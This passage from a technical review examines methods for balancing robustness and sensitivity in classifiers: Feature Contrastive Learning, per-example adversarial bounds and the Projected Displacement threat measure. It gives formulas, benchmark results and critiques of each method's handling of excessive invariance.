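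The loss has the same ambiguity. It pulls the altered digit $x_i$ towards an unaltered image $x$, but the paper doesn't specify whether $x$ is the digit the attack started from. If it is, and the attack turned a 3 into a 5, training pulls the 5 towards the 3 and teaches the model excessive invariance. Balanced Adversarial Training instead pushes a sentence away from a version in which a word is replaced by its antonym. A test on human-labelled digits would show whether the invariance term reduces excessive invariance or increases it.

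### Adding noise to the pixels that seem unimportant

Gaussian noise in training normally covers every pixel, useful or not. Kim, Glasner and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Robustness and Sensitivity using Feature Contrastive Learning*, choose which pixels get the noise. They define the utility of pixel $j$ in image $x$ as

$$u_j=\left|\frac{\partial\,\ell(f(x),y)}{\partial x_j}\right|,$$

which is how fast the loss changes as the pixel changes. A pixel can have high utility in one image and low utility in another. The method first trains the network normally for a while, because early estimates of utility are unreliable. It then repeats these steps:

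1. Compute the utility of every pixel in a training image.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the $k$ pixels with the lowest utility, which gives the representation $z^+$.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the $k$ pixels with the highest utility, which gives the representation $z^-$.
4. Pull $z^+$ towards the clean image's representation $z$, and push $z^-$ and other images' representations away from it.

The contrastive loss for the last step, which training adds to cross-entropy, is

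$$-\log\frac{e^{s(z,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(z,z^+)/\tau}+\sum_{z'}e^{s(z,z')/\tau}},$$

where $s$ is the cosine of the angle between two representations, $z'$ runs over all the representations to push away, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest of them.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST digits with a second, smaller digit in one corner. The corner digit changes the class of a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 but is irrelevant for 5 to 9, so a simple rule gives the true label. They made the changed classes about 100 times rarer than the others in training but just as common in testing. On clean test images, the method scored 92.1% and ordinary training scored 92.5%, so the method didn't make the network noticeably better at using the corner digit. With 15% of the pixels replaced by random greys, the method scored 63.8% and ordinary training 41.2%, so it made the network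 more resistant to noise without much loss of sensitivity.

They ran a similar noise test on small photographs. The table gives accuracy averaged over five training runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, noisy | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 13.2% | 73.2% | 3.7% |
| Gaussian noise on every pixel | 93.8% | 34.1% | 73.0% | 8.1% |
| Feature Contrastive Learning | 93.8% | 37.5% | 72.5% | 14.8% |
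| Gaussian noise in a random patch | 93.3% | 78.4% | 73.2% | 3.9% |
| Random patch and Feature Contrastive Learning | 93.5% | 82.1% | 72.5% | 15.9% |

On CIFAR-10, Feature Contrastive Learning's advantage over adding noise to every pixel was within the variation between runs. Adding noise to a randomly placed patch, without estimating utility, helped far more. On CIFAR-100, the random patch didn't help, but Feature Contrastive Learning did. On ImageNet photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, it raised average accuracy only from 34.1% to 34.4%.

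Kim and colleagues also compared the network's responses with human judgements, using film reviews in which people had rated the strength of feeling in each word. The network was trained only on whether each whole sentence was positive or negative. Feature Contrastive Learning did not change its accuracy of 87.5%, but raised the correlation between its response to each word and people's ratings from 0.67 to 0.76. In "A well-made and often lovely depiction of the mysteries of friendship", the ordinary network responded most to "friendship" and not at all to "well-made". The network trained with Feature Contrastive Learning responded most to "lovely" and "well-made".

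This is evidence that the estimate can move a network closer to human judgement, although it left out words with neutral ratings. It doesn't test invariance examples, because nobody altered a sentence until its true label changed and then checked the prediction. Kim and colleagues also exclude adversarial changes from their aims. They point out that a network that responds to useful features shouldn't be robust to changes in those features.

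For text, the utility formula misses the words that the network wrongly ignores, a flaw that matters for excessive invariance. The formula compares the loss before and after removing a word. Kim and colleagues say a word has high utility if removing it changes the true label but not the prediction. But their formula uses the original label both times, so the utility is zero if the prediction stays the same.

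The same thing happens with the gradient. In Tramèr and colleagues' two-class problem, $x_1$ determines the true label and $x_2$ is a clue that usually agrees with it. If a network uses only $x_2$, its loss doesn't change with $x_1$, so $x_1$ has zero utility. With $k=1$, the method would entrench the network's error by adding noise to $x_1$, which trains the network to ignore it, and by training the network to respond more strongly to $x_2$.

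This problem didn't arise with the corner digits, because the training set contained about 250 images in which they changed the class, so cross-entropy alone encouraged the network to use them. Kim and colleagues suggest that the estimate of utility could also come from another model, such as one trained on more data. That would help if the other model uses the features that the first one doesn't.

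### A separate limit for each image

Several methods keep an ordinary norm but vary the bound from one training image to the next. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes two earlier ones. Max-Margin Adversarial training looks for the bound that gives each example the widest margin, and Customized Adversarial Training also softens the labels of examples that get larger perturbations. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) ranks examples by the network's confidence and uses the ranking to set each bound, instead of using 8/255 for every example. *Robust Alignment* (2026) shrinks each attack and checks whether it still fools the network, then uses a different loss for examples near the network's decision boundary.

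These methods use the network's boundary, which can be far from the true one. The network that uses only $x_2$ has its boundary at a distance of 1 from the input $(0.5, 1)$, but the true label changes at a distance of 0.5. A bound chosen to match the network's margin would be twice as large as the safe one.

The strongest recent proposal uses labelled images instead of the network to set the limits. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* calls its measure Projected Displacement. For an image $x$, it takes 50 representative training images from every other class and treats the direction towards each one as unsafe. The threat of a change $\delta$ is

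$$d_{\text{PD}}(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde x}\ \frac{\max(\delta\cdot u,\,0)}{\tfrac12\lVert\tilde x-x\rVert_2},\qquad u=\frac{\tilde x-x}{\lVert\tilde x-x\rVert_2},$$

where $\tilde x$ runs over the representative images. Suppose an image is at $(0,0)$ and the only representative of another class is at $(4,0)$. The change $(1,0)$ has a threat of 0.5, and $(2,0)$, which goes halfway to the other image, has a threat of 1. A change of $(0,3)$ is longer than either but has a threat of 0, because it doesn't move towards the other class.

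If the true class regions were known exactly, a version of this measure would give every label-changing edit a threat above 1. A network could then withstand every change with a threat below 1 without losing accuracy. The practical version uses training images in place of the class regions, and its factor of one half is a guess at where the label changes.

The paper tests the measure on ImageNet. It treats 150 corruptions, such as blur, noise and compression at several strengths, as safe changes, and the difference between two photographs from different classes as an unsafe change. No $L_\infty$ bound could exclude the unsafe changes without also excluding many safe ones. Projected Displacement and DreamSim both separated the two groups fairly well, and Projected Displacement did so without a pretrained network. However, replacing one photograph with another is a much larger change than an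 attacker would need to make.

The paper also reports that robust ImageNet networks are more accurate when the measure limits the attacks. With an $L_\infty$ bound of 16/255, the best network's accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and another's rose from 4% to 17%. The paper interprets this as a sign that the limit removes unsafe changes. But as written, the test also sets the limit on threat to 16/255, and a change reaches that limit after going only about 3% of the way to a representative image, so most of the changes it excludes probably didn't alter the true label. The test also shrank the results of an existing attack to fit the new limit, so an attack designed for the measure might lower the accuracy.

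Projected Displacement is so far a way to evaluate networks. The paper leaves training methods to later work and includes no human labels for altered images. A rough check is possible with an image from Tramèr and colleagues, who replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of $L_2$ length 19. The threat of that edit can exceed 1 only if a representative image of another class is less than 38 away from the original. Balasubramanian and colleagues' measurements suggest that two ImageNet photographs are typically about 150 apart. At that distance, the edit's threat is at most about 0.25, so the pineapple would probably count as safe under this measure.

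The measure misses this edit because its representative images are all complete photographs, and a goldfinch photograph with the bird replaced by a pineapple is still mostly the same photograph. Adding edited images like this one to the representatives would correct the estimate, but someone would have to make and label them.
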